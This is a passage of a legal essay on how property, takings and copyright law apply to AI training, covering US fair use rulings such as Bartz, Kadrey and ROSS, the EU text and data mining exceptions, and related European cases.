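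Just compensation normally means fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. This undercompensates anyone who, like Kelo, was not willing to sell at that price. In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously accepted a lower measure for tax sales. Isabella County in Michigan had seized a house over about $2,200 in taxes and fees that the owner's estate says he never owed. The county appraised the house at $194,400 but auctioned it for about $76,000, and the buyer soon resold it for $195,000. The court ruled that the county owed only the auction price less the debt. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Taxpayers Are Not Entitled To Receive* (2026) quotes the condition that the sale procedure must be fair. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*, objects that compensation should be based on what the owner lost,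 not what the government gained, a difference of more than $100,000 in this case. The court worried that counties would lose money on tax sales if they had to make up such differences.

Congress has also given private companies the power to take land, for example to build gas pipelines. The companies have to pay owners for the land, and in November 2026 the Supreme Court heard argument on whether federal or state law determines the amount. The justices seemed to favour federal law, according to Law360's *Justices Signal Support For Feds In Pipeline Payout Fight*.

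### "Just terms" in Australia

Section 51(xxxi) of the Australian Constitution, in force since 1901, lets the federal parliament make laws for "the acquisition of property on just terms" from any state or person. It draws on the American clause but differs from it in two ways that matter for data. First, Australia's High Court held in *Grace Bros v Commonwealth* (1946) that just terms must be fair to both the owner and the country, so judges may weigh the public's interest as well as the owner's loss. Second, the clause applies only if somebody acquires property, whereas American courts look mainly at what the owner has lost. When parliament banned logos on cigarette packets, the tobacco companies argued that it had taken their trade marks. The court rejected the claim in 2012 because the companies had lost the use of their marks but nobody else had gained any property.

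The clause also applies to some of the land taken without treaty. *Mabo* set a general rule against compensation, but the High Court held in *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (2025) that the clause protects native title against federal acquisitions in the Northern Territory. The Gumatj people, on whose land the federal government had allowed bauxite mining, brought the claim.

### Monsanto's test data

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test results on its safety. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. Congress allowed the EPA to use one company's data when judging a rival's application, which spared the rival the cost of repeating the tests, and to disclose much of the health and safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a trial judge agreed that the law gave its competitors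 "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". The government appealed, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court considered in turn whether the data were property, whether the EPA had taken them, whether it had done so for a public use, and whether Monsanto could get just compensation.

The justices held that the data were property to the extent that they were trade secrets under Missouri law. They noted that property can include the products of a person's "labour and invention", and cited the chapter of Locke that Bulkley had used against the Mohegans. It did not matter that Monsanto could still use its files. A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it, so its owner loses the property once they can use it. This reasoning does not help the author of an open web page, since publication destroys a trade secret, though not copyright.

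Whether the EPA had taken the data depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted them, and so on the law in force on that day:

| Date of submission | What the law promised | A taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | The pesticide statute was silent; a general criminal law forbade officials to disclose trade secrets without authority | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA would not disclose data that qualified as trade secrets, or use them for rivals without consent | Yes, unless Monsanto received just compensation |
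| From 1 October 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients; paid use by rivals until year 15; much health and safety data open to the public | No |

The same report could therefore have different protection depending on whether Monsanto filed it in September or October 1978. In September the company was relying on an explicit government guarantee, but in October it knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its product. The court added that a company unhappy with those terms could keep its data and sell only abroad.

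Justice O'Connor agreed with most of this but not with the treatment of the oldest data. She noted that before 1972 an official who disclosed trade secrets without authority risked criminal punishment, which gave Monsanto at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 statute did. Her objection seems right. If the test counts only explicit promises, a government can avoid liability by promising nothing, or by announcing in advance that it will take the property. The court required such conditions to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, but that requirement is easy to meet. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the court limited the argument, holding that permission to sell ordinary produce is not a special benefit for which the government may demand property in return.

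The court readily accepted that the public use condition was met, although rivals benefited most directly. Congress had wanted to avoid duplicate research and bring more competitors into the market, and the court left it to Congress to judge whether the scheme would do so.

The payment scheme worked like a statutory licence, a permission that the law grants in return for payment and that the rightholder cannot refuse. Under the 1978 rules, a rival that wanted to rely on the data had to send the original submitter an offer of payment and prove to the EPA that it had done so. If the companies had not agreed on a price, or a way to set one, after ninety days, either could ask a federal mediation service to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision was final except in cases of fraud or similar misconduct. A submitter that refused to take part lost its right to payment, and the rival's registration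 went ahead during the dispute. If the award fell short of the market value that Monsanto had lost on data from the protected period, the company could sue the government for the rest, but it could not stop the rival from using the data.

The trial judge had thought the statute too vague because it gave arbitrators no formula for the price. Other pesticide makers attacked the limit on court review, and a lower court struck down a key provision for a second time, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's appeal. The Supreme Court upheld the arbitration scheme in 1985. The scheme depended on the rival's offer because the original submitter learned from it that someone wanted to use its data and whom to ask for payment.

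## Does fair use in the United States cover training?

Congress has passed no detailed scheme for AI training like the one it gave pesticide makers for using one another's test data, which set even the number of days they had to agree on a price. American judges therefore apply the fair use rule in section 107 of the Copyright Act of 1976. A company that wins on fair use owes the rightholder nothing, and one that loses may owe up to $150,000 for each work it copied wilfully. Anthropic and Meta won fair use rulings on training in California in June 2025. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, lost in Philadelphia in September 2026. The largest case, against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, awaits a ruling.

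### The four factors

Section 107 names four factors that a judge must consider:

1. *The purpose and character of the use*, including whether it is commercial. A transformative use, which serves a new purpose or adds a new character, does better here.
2. *The nature of the copyrighted work.* Copying a novel is harder to defend than copying a table of facts.
3. *The amount copied*, compared with the whole work and with what the purpose required.
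4. *The effect on the market* for the work, or on its value.

Judges weigh the four together, and the statute gives them no formula. In practice the first and fourth usually decide the case.

The rightholder must first show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected wording. Fair use is a defence, so the defendant must then prove it, which in principle includes showing that the copying does little harm to the market. But the three AI rulings came at summary judgment, where a judge decides without a trial because the evidence leaves no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. A rightholder who brings no evidence of market harm at that stage can lose on that issue even though the defendant has the burden of proof, as the authors who sued Meta did.

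### A library search engine and a portrait of Prince

Google had scanned more than 20 million library books by the time the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, decided *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). It had not asked permission from authors whose books were in copyright. Anyone could search the scans, and for most books in copyright Google showed up to three snippets per search, each about an eighth of a page. Researchers working for the authors spent weeks trying to reconstruct books from snippets and recovered at most 16 per cent of a text. Judge Pierre Leval, who had introduced the idea of transformative use in a 1990 article, ruled for Google. He held that a tool for finding which books contain a phrase has a different purpose from the books, and that scattered snippets could not replace them. He also wrote that the case tested the boundaries of fair use.

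Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thinks this settles most of the argument about training. In his amicus brief in the New York case (a submission from someone who is not a party), *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) argues that courts have held for two decades that technical copying is fair if it does not convey the author's expression to a new audience and does no significant harm to the market. He cites a ruling on software that stores students' essays to check new ones for plagiarism. The Copyright Alliance, a trade group for rightholders, argues in its own brief that Google Books is different because Google's search tool pointed readers to books, whereas a chatbot writes prose they might read instead.

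The Supreme Court narrowed transformative use in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). In 1984 Vanity Fair paid the photographer Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her portrait of Prince as the basis for one illustration by Andy Warhol. Warhol made a whole series from it. When Prince died in 2016, Warhol's foundation licensed another picture from the series for a magazine cover, for $10,250, and Goldsmith received nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. Seven of the nine justices held that this was not enough. They considered only the licensing of the picture to a magazine, and Goldsmith also licenses her photographs of Prince to magazines. They ruled only on the first fair use factor and did not decide whether Warhol had acted lawfully in making the series.

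Since *Warhol*, judges have had to weigh how far the copier's purpose differs from the original's against how commercial the copying is, so it matters a great deal how they describe the copier's purpose. A developer can accurately say that it copies novels to find statistical patterns in language, which is not why people read novels, while a publisher can just as accurately say that the developer copies articles to build a machine that writes articles.

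### *Bartz v. Anthropic*: training and the library

Judge William Alsup preferred the developer's description. His own summary, which Sookman (2025), in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use*, reproduces, separates three things that Anthropic did with books:

- It trained Claude on them, which he called "exceedingly transformative" and fair.
- It bought printed books and scanned them, which was also fair, because each scan replaced a paper copy and Anthropic gave none away.
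- It filled a permanent library with pirated copies, which was not fair.

On training, Alsup compared the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. He reasoned that people read books, remember them and draw on them for years, and nobody expects them to pay each time. The plaintiffs did not allege that the model's output copied their books, so he did not consider that question. When they argued that AI would flood the market with competing books, Alsup answered that they might as well complain about schools teaching children to write well, since copyright does not protect authors from competition.

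The second and third factors partly offset each other. *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, records that the second factor weighed against Anthropic because it had chosen the books for their expressive qualities. The third favoured training because a good model reasonably needs a large quantity of high-quality text, even though Anthropic did not need any particular book.

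Alsup treated the library as a separate use whose purpose was to have the books. He doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book they could have bought, even to train on it and delete it at once, and called such piracy "inherently, irredeemably infringing". But he based his decision instead on the fact that Anthropic kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again, as the passage in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) shows. A developer that pirates books, trains on them and deletes them at once could therefore still argue fair use. Anthropic later settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court has reviewed Alsup's reasoning.

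The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* welcomes the ruling on piracy but little else. It complains that Alsup gave too little attention to the fourth factor and misread *Warhol*.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and the flooded market

Two days after Alsup signed his order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (Chhabria, 2025) and disagreed with much of Alsup's reasoning. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative, since people use Llama for many tasks a book cannot do. But he thought the case depended on the fourth factor, and considered three ways Meta might have harmed the market.

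The thirteen authors mainly argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. Experts who tried to extract the authors' text from Llama never got more than 50 words of any of the books. That result would not hold for every book, since Cooper extracted a whole Harry Potter novel from a Llama model.

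Chhabria was far more interested in the third argument, now called market dilution. A model trained on books can help people produce huge numbers of competing books, which can draw readers away from the originals without copying a sentence from them. He gave biographies as an example. People would still buy *Master of the Senate*, Robert Caro's famous book about Lyndon B. Johnson, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose sales, and fewer people would write biographies. Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren because no child can produce competing works nearly as fast.

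But the authors had hardly argued dilution, and Chhabria wrote that they had presented "no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). Meta had offered evidence that Llama had not hurt their sales, so he had to rule for Meta on the fourth factor and in the case. He stressed that he had not declared Meta's training lawful in general, and the ruling covers only the thirteen authors. He even suggested that such training would be illegal in most cases (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025, *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta*). Other judges may ignore that remark because the result did not depend on it.

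The two judges also treated piracy differently. Chhabria regarded Meta's downloads as a step towards training and judged them by that purpose, while Alsup regarded the library as a separate use. Chhabria left open a separate claim about Meta's use of peer-to-peer networks, where people who download a file usually also share it. He dismissed the claim that Meta broke the law by removing copyright notices, because that claim depended on infringement and he had found the copying fair.

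A serious objection to the dilution theory is that copyright has never protected a novelist from competition with other people's novels. Sag argues that copyright gives rights to individuals and is a poor fit for a harm that falls on authors collectively. A romance writer loses readers to machine-written romances whether or not the model trained on her books, and a model trained only on licensed text could also write romances. In the theory's favor, the fourth factor concerns the effect on the market, and the Supreme Court has told judges to consider what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. A developer therefore can't excuse itself by saying that any one book made little difference. The theory seems strongest where rightholders can show that the model writes competing books much better, or more cheaply, because it trained on theirs, which no one had to prove in *Kadrey*.

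### The Copyright Office's scale

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed dilution on 9 May 2025, in the third part of its report on AI. The Office advises Congress, and judges need not follow its opinions. The report concluded that some training is fair and some is not. Non-commercial research with a model that cannot reproduce the works is likely to be fair. Copying expressive works from pirate sites to generate material that competes with them is unlikely to be fair where the developer could reasonably have bought a licence. Many cases fall between these two.

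The Office rejected the common defence that training takes only unprotected information about language, because a model learns how authors choose and arrange words, which is what copyright protects in their writing. It also rejected the common defence that a model learns as a student does, because a student keeps an imperfect impression of a book, whereas a developer makes perfect copies of millions. The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory", but thought the wording of the fourth factor covered it. It also counted lost licence fees as harm wherever a market for licences exists or is likely to develop, and advised the government to let that market grow for now.

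The Office issued the report as a "pre-publication version", and the White House dismissed the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the next day. Within seven weeks, Alsup rejected the dilution theory and Chhabria adopted it, but both refused to count lost licence fees.

### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*: a rival search tool

*ROSS* is the first decision by a US appeals court on AI training, and it concerns a search tool that does not generate text. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. The company ROSS wanted lawyers to be able to ask a question in plain English and get back passages from judgments. It had about ten million judgments, which are not under copyright, but it needed examples of good answers to train the tool.

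ROSS hired LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judgments, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based thousands of questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS's program learned from these examples which passages answer which questions. ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that the questions resembled more closely than they resembled the judgments. The trial judge found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243 of them.

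In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected ROSS's defence in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, revising parts of his own 2023 opinion in the case. ROSS appealed, and in September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, agreed with Bibas.

ROSS mainly argued that it had used the headnotes for a new purpose. Westlaw shows them to lawyers, while ROSS used them only to train its program and never showed them to customers. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the judges focused on the product rather than the training. Westlaw uses the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a tool for the same purpose. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the reasoning factor by factor and quotes the court's conclusion that the use was "minimally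 transformative, at best".

The judges distinguished ROSS's copying from two groups of earlier cases. Google's book search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS wanted lawyers to cancel Westlaw. It advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. In the software cases, programmers had to copy code to reach the unprotected parts and make programs work together. ROSS could have written its questions from the free judgments but used headnotes because it was quicker. The court wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

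The second factor slightly favoured ROSS, because headnotes are published and largely factual. On the third, ROSS argued that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. (That would be about 22,400, ten times the 2,243 in the ruling.) The judges answered that each headnote is a complete work, and that ROSS had needed none of them. The fourth factor favoured Thomson Reuters, because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. ROSS's conduct didn't help its case either, because it had tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after learning that this broke the terms of use.

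| | *Bartz*: training | *Bartz*: pirated library | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Nature of the work | Unfair | Unfair | Unfair | Slightly fair |
| Amount copied | Fair | Unfair | Fair | Unfair |
| Market effect | Fair | Unfair | Fair, for lack of evidence | Unfair |
| Result | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

The judges called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and said ROSS's AI was not generative. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in cases about generative AI.

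The Authors Alliance and the Copyright Alliance have drawn opposite lessons from the decision. The Authors Alliance, which represents writers who want their work to circulate widely, supported ROSS in the appeal (Authors Alliance, 2025). In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), it objects that the judges did fair use a disservice and misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. A headnote is an obvious candidate for merger, because an editor has little freedom when stating one point of law accurately in a sentence or two, close to the judge's own words. Writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) reads the decision as a warning to chatbot makers.

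The warning applies to some products more than others. If judges ask what the finished product is for, a chatbot that answers questions about today's news looks much like ROSS from a newspaper's point of view, while a coding assistant that learned its English partly from novels does not compete with the novelists. A general-purpose model both answers news questions and writes code, and the Third Circuit did not have to decide how to treat a product with many purposes.

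### Does a lost licence fee count as harm?

Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost licence fees for training as market harm under the fourth factor, and Chhabria's reason was that counting them would be circular. Suppose a critic quotes two lines of a poem in a review without buying a licence, which the poet would have sold for ten dollars. If the lost ten dollars counted as market harm, the fourth factor would favour the poet whenever a quotation was unlicensed. But the critic needs a licence only if the quotation is not fair use, which is what the judge is trying to decide.

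The Second Circuit, whose precedents bind the New York judge, has ruled both ways on lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), scientists at an oil company photocopied journal articles for their files. The court counted the lost fees as harm because publishers already had a working system for selling photocopying licences. To avoid circular reasoning, it limited such harm to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher printed small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band after failing to agree on a fee. The court did not count the lost fee, because the use was transformative and a rightholder cannot claim a transformative market just by offering to sell licences in it.

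Rightholders say that training now resembles photocopying in 1994. The Copyright Alliance lists OpenAI's 2023 licensing deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, and Amazon's 2025 deal with the New York Times. Sag replies that companies sign such deals to get access to material or to avoid lawsuits, so the deals don't prove that a broader market exists. He adds that licensing the whole internet is impossible. OpenAI's statement that it does not seek partnerships solely for publicly available data supports his account of why companies sign. But OpenAI can keep that policy only because it believes that copying open pages is lawful. If judges had ruled against it in 2023, it would have had to buy licences for those pages, and a market would exist.

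The circularity is a problem mainly when the lost licensing fee is the only harm. In *ROSS*, the district judge had also counted damage to a potential market for training data, but the appeals court had a simpler ground because ROSS was taking Westlaw's customers. Where a developer's product does not compete with the works, the *Texaco* test seems the fairest available. It gives different answers for different works because publishers already license books and news archives, while nobody has a workable way to license forum posts.

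### The litigation in New York

Judge Sidney Stein has to apply all this to OpenAI and Microsoft. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued three months later. In April 2025, a dozen similar cases went to Stein's court in Manhattan. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

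In their September motions for summary judgment, OpenAI and Microsoft say that their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers and authors say that the companies copied without a licence, partly from pirate sources, to make products that compete with the originals. The news publishers also object to chatbots retrieving their articles to answer questions. They also deny that publishing an article online implies a licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

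OpenAI's expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 verbatim outputs, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in 830,000, which supports the claim that ChatGPT rarely reproduces articles word for word. But at that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 such outputs. The search also doesn't count articles that ChatGPT paraphrases, or readers who stop visiting the newspaper's site.

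Outsiders had submitted 52 amicus briefs by the 30 October deadline, with 26 supporting the plaintiffs, 18 the defendants and eight neither side (Albanese, 2026, *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus*). The US Department of Justice had already urged Stein to find that training is fair use. The Association of American Publishers and its allies called unlicensed training "uncompensated appropriation" where licensing is practical. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the American Library Association and the Authors Alliance on OpenAI's side and the economist Joseph Stiglitz on the publishers'. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supported neither side.

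In October the plaintiffs lost one piece of evidence on dilution when Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI-written books were displacing human ones. OpenAI's lawyers had said that the study's author did not disclose a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies any conflict, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. They may have other evidence of dilution, and they need it, because Chhabria decided *Kadrey* for Meta after finding that the plaintiffs there lacked it.

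The parties filed their last briefs in November. Stein will hold a hearing and then rule on an agreed record of facts, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). He does not have to follow the California judges or the Third Circuit, but he must follow *Google Books*, *Texaco* and *Warhol*. The loser can appeal to the Second Circuit.

### What fair use leaves out

A fair use ruling decides whether a particular defendant infringed copyright in particular works. It could matter to Like Company, the Hungarian publisher, if it sued in America, because its wording has a market. It offers much less to the reader who commented under her own name on the dolphin story. She may own the copyright in her comment, but if she is American she can't sue until she has registered it with the Copyright Office. Even then, the fourth factor would give her little support, because she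 never meant to sell the comment. Her real objection may be that a company has taken her name and opinions, which no factor in section 107 covers. A ruling offers nothing for the fishermen's song, which has no copyright, so the question of fair use never arises.

Fair use also does not depend on the copyright holder's consent. In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew asked to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and released the parody even though the publisher refused. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against them, since nobody needs permission for a fair use. This makes sense for parody, because few people license mockery of their own work. Applied to training, it puts an author who has written to every AI company to refuse in the same position as one who has never heard of them.

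Defenders of fair use can reply that it takes nothing from authors, because Congress created their rights and left fair uses out of them from the start. An author who loses on fair use therefore had no right to forbid the copying. This is a good answer on legality, and it distinguishes copyright from the farmer's field, which the railway had to pay for. It is weaker on legitimacy, because it assumes that Congress put the boundary in the right place for a technology it had never seen. The statute's examples of fair use are criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research.

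The judge who applies those words has proper authority and is independent of the company, both of which the Requerimiento lacked. But the judge rules years after the copying and can only find the use fair or unfair. Susette Kelo received the market price for the house she lost against her will, while an author who loses on fair use receives nothing, however much the copying was worth to the company.

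## What do text and data mining exceptions allow?

A 2019 EU directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining unless the rightholder has objected in the required form. Developers argue that this exception covers AI training, but the EU's highest court has not yet ruled on the question. Under American fair use, an author gains nothing by telling AI companies not to use her work.

### Articles 3 and 4

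The directive defines text and data mining as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text ..." to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. A typical user in 2019 was a biologist who ran software over fifty thousand papers to find which proteins other researchers mention alongside which diseases. Her university had paid for access to the papers, but the software had to copy them first, and copying needs the publisher's permission unless an exception applies.

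Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations, libraries and museums copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies to check their results, and a publisher can't forbid the mining by contract. A research organisation does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

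Article 4 is for everyone else, including companies that mine for profit. It sets three conditions:

- *Lawful access.* The copier may use pages that are open to anyone, or a subscription it has paid for.
- *No reservation.* The exception lapses if the rightholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work. For material online, the reservation should be machine-readable. A site can put one in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages.
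- *Limited storage.* The copier may keep its copies only as long as it needs them for mining, as Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, pointed out to the EU authorities.

Once the rightholder has opted out, a company needs a licence, but a university can continue mining under Article 3. Neither Article 3 nor Article 4 requires payment to the rightholder.

Anthropic's library would have failed Article 4's conditions. The pirated books came from unlawful sources, and Anthropic planned to keep every book "forever", including those it bought, so it was not storing them only for mining. Judge Alsup's ruling on the purchased books was therefore more favorable to Anthropic than Article 4 would have been.

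### An opinion on training

Like Company's case over the dolphin story is the first about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. The Court's Advocates General are independent advisers who propose a solution before the judges deliberate. On 3 November 2026, one of them advised the judges not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

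By then the publisher's case looked weaker than it had at the start. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Like Company claims no copyright in its articles and relies only on press publishers' right over online use. In early accounts, Gemini had reproduced much of the dolphin story, but according to the opinion, its summary included several details that the article did not contain, such as the dimensions and volume of a pool. Szpunar thought the summary probably did not infringe.

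He gave two reasons for leaving the training questions alone. Nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is all that the publishers' right covers. He then dealt with the questions anyway for the sake of completeness, with a warning that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. His reasoning runs as follows:

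1. Training involves acts of reproduction, the legal term for copying. Szpunar considered the preparation of the data, the training itself and the finished model under this heading.
2. The mining exception covers these reproductions as a rule. He reached this conclusion from the wording of the exception, its context and its purpose.
3. The three-step test, a treaty rule that limits copyright exceptions, does not require a narrower reading.

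KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), an article on a German technology site, describes the limits he attached to the permission. A developer may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as shadow libraries, or bypass technical barriers. It must also respect opt-outs in robots.txt, and even a sentence in a site's terms of use may count as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

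In AFP's *La justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026), a Google spokesman said Szpunar had recognised that EU law allows training on publicly available information. This omits the opt-out. If a newspaper has reserved its rights, Article 4 does not let Google mine its articles, even if anyone can read them.

Szpunar was stricter about what a chatbot does with articles it retrieves to answer a question. He thinks the provider can infringe the publishers' right if the chatbot got past a paywall or a block on scraping, or if its answer follows the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their pages open have implicitly agreed to such use.

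Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, according to the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). AFP expects a judgment within about six months and notes that the judges usually follow their advisers. In late November, Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation. If the judges follow Szpunar completely, they will not address training, and developers will have only his provisional view to cite in the next case.

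### The three-step test

The three-step test allows countries to make exceptions to copyright only in certain special cases. The exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's interests. Governments agreed on the test in 1967, when they revised the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. The 1994 agreement on intellectual property that binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) repeats it, as does the 2019 directive.

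The best guide to these phrases is a WTO panel decision from 2000. The European Communities had complained about an American law that let most bars and restaurants play broadcast music without paying the composers. The panel found that this exemption failed all three steps. It held that an exception covering most of the businesses in question was not a special case. It also held that a use conflicts with normal exploitation if it competes with the ways rightholders make money from their works, including ways not yet in use that could plausibly become important.

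Applied to training, this reasoning gives rightholders a serious argument. Article 4 covers every company and nearly every kind of work, publishers already sell training licences, and trained models write articles and songs that compete with the originals. *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), a post on the copyright law blog IPKat, similarly argues that normal exploitation includes emerging markets and that a model fails the test if its output competes with the works. It also rejects the claim that training copies only the non-expressive parts of a work, which the U.S. Copyright Office had rejected a few months earlier.

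Szpunar conceded more of this than his conclusion suggests. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, by the legal scholar Schrepel (2026), goes through his opinion point by point. Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But he also says that copyright does not protect against competition as such and that individual licences would be costly to arrange. He adds that where such costs are high, a fixed tariff may work better than separate deals. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source.

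The opt-out is a better defence of Article 4 than any of these. A publisher can reserve its rights and then sell licences, so the exception need not destroy the licensing market. This also avoids most of the circularity that troubled Judge Chhabria, since whether a publisher can charge depends on whether it has opted out. The defence depends on how well the opt-out works, though, and a publisher that opts out today can't remove its articles from models that companies have already trained.

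Competition from machine-written work is harder to fit into the test. The treaty protects the exploitation of "the work", but this competition harms authors collectively, so Sag's objection to market dilution applies here too. Rightholders have a stronger argument when a newspaper's readers get the day's news from a chatbot, but most of that damage comes from retrieval, which Szpunar deals with separately.

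Other critics say that training is not mining. The law professor Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober argued in a 2024 study for German artists' groups that mining extracts the information in a text, while a generative model also learns how the author expressed it. The biologist wants the facts about proteins in the papers and has no use for their prose. The difference is real, but the directive's definition does not mention it. The definition covers "any" automated technique that generates information including patterns and correlations, and the probability that one word follows another is a correlation, so Szpunar seems right on the wording.

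The critics have a better case on history. *Technological Determination of AI-Relevant Press and Copyright Law* (Hoffmann, 2025), a paper from the Max Planck Institute in Munich, observes that the text and data mining exception has struggled to keep pace with the technology. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (Dornis and Lucchi, 2025) argues that training may involve reproduction and that showing a chatbot's output to the public may need permission too. On this view, a company could train its model lawfully and still infringe by showing users the output.

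Some scholars who worry about creators do not want a stricter rule. The European Copyright Society, a group of academics with no stakeholder funding, urged the Court to be cautious because the Hungarian questions confuse chatbots, language models and search engines. It warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy in which mostly foreign multinationals sell AI as a service, while creators still get no say and no fair share of the revenue. The concern is reasonable, because if every page needed a licence, only the companies that already dominate the market could afford the licences.

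Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, calls the opt-out balanced but prefers to describe it as a trade-off, because easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for owners. Biga adds that copyright still protects creators when a model's output copies their work. That protection does not help a songwriter who loses commissions to AI-generated songs that copy none of her lines.

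### Courts in Hamburg, Munich and London

The photographer Robert Kneschke found one of his pictures listed in the collection of LAION, the German non-profit whose data Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. The collection holds links and captions, but LAION had to download the picture to check that the caption matched it. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court rejected Kneschke's claim. According to the law firm REVERA, the court held that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research and did not decide whether the commercial exception would apply. An appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025.

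The ruling shows how Articles 3 and 4 can work together. A non-profit can assemble a collection under Article 3, which has no opt-out, and publish it. Any company can then train on the collection, but it must rely on Article 4 to download the pictures and respect the photographers' opt-outs when it does.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT would produce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were stored in the model's weights, that this was copying, and that the mining exception did not allow it. The court reasoned that the exception covers copies made to analyse a text, and that a model that can reproduce a song's lyrics contains more than the results of that analysis.

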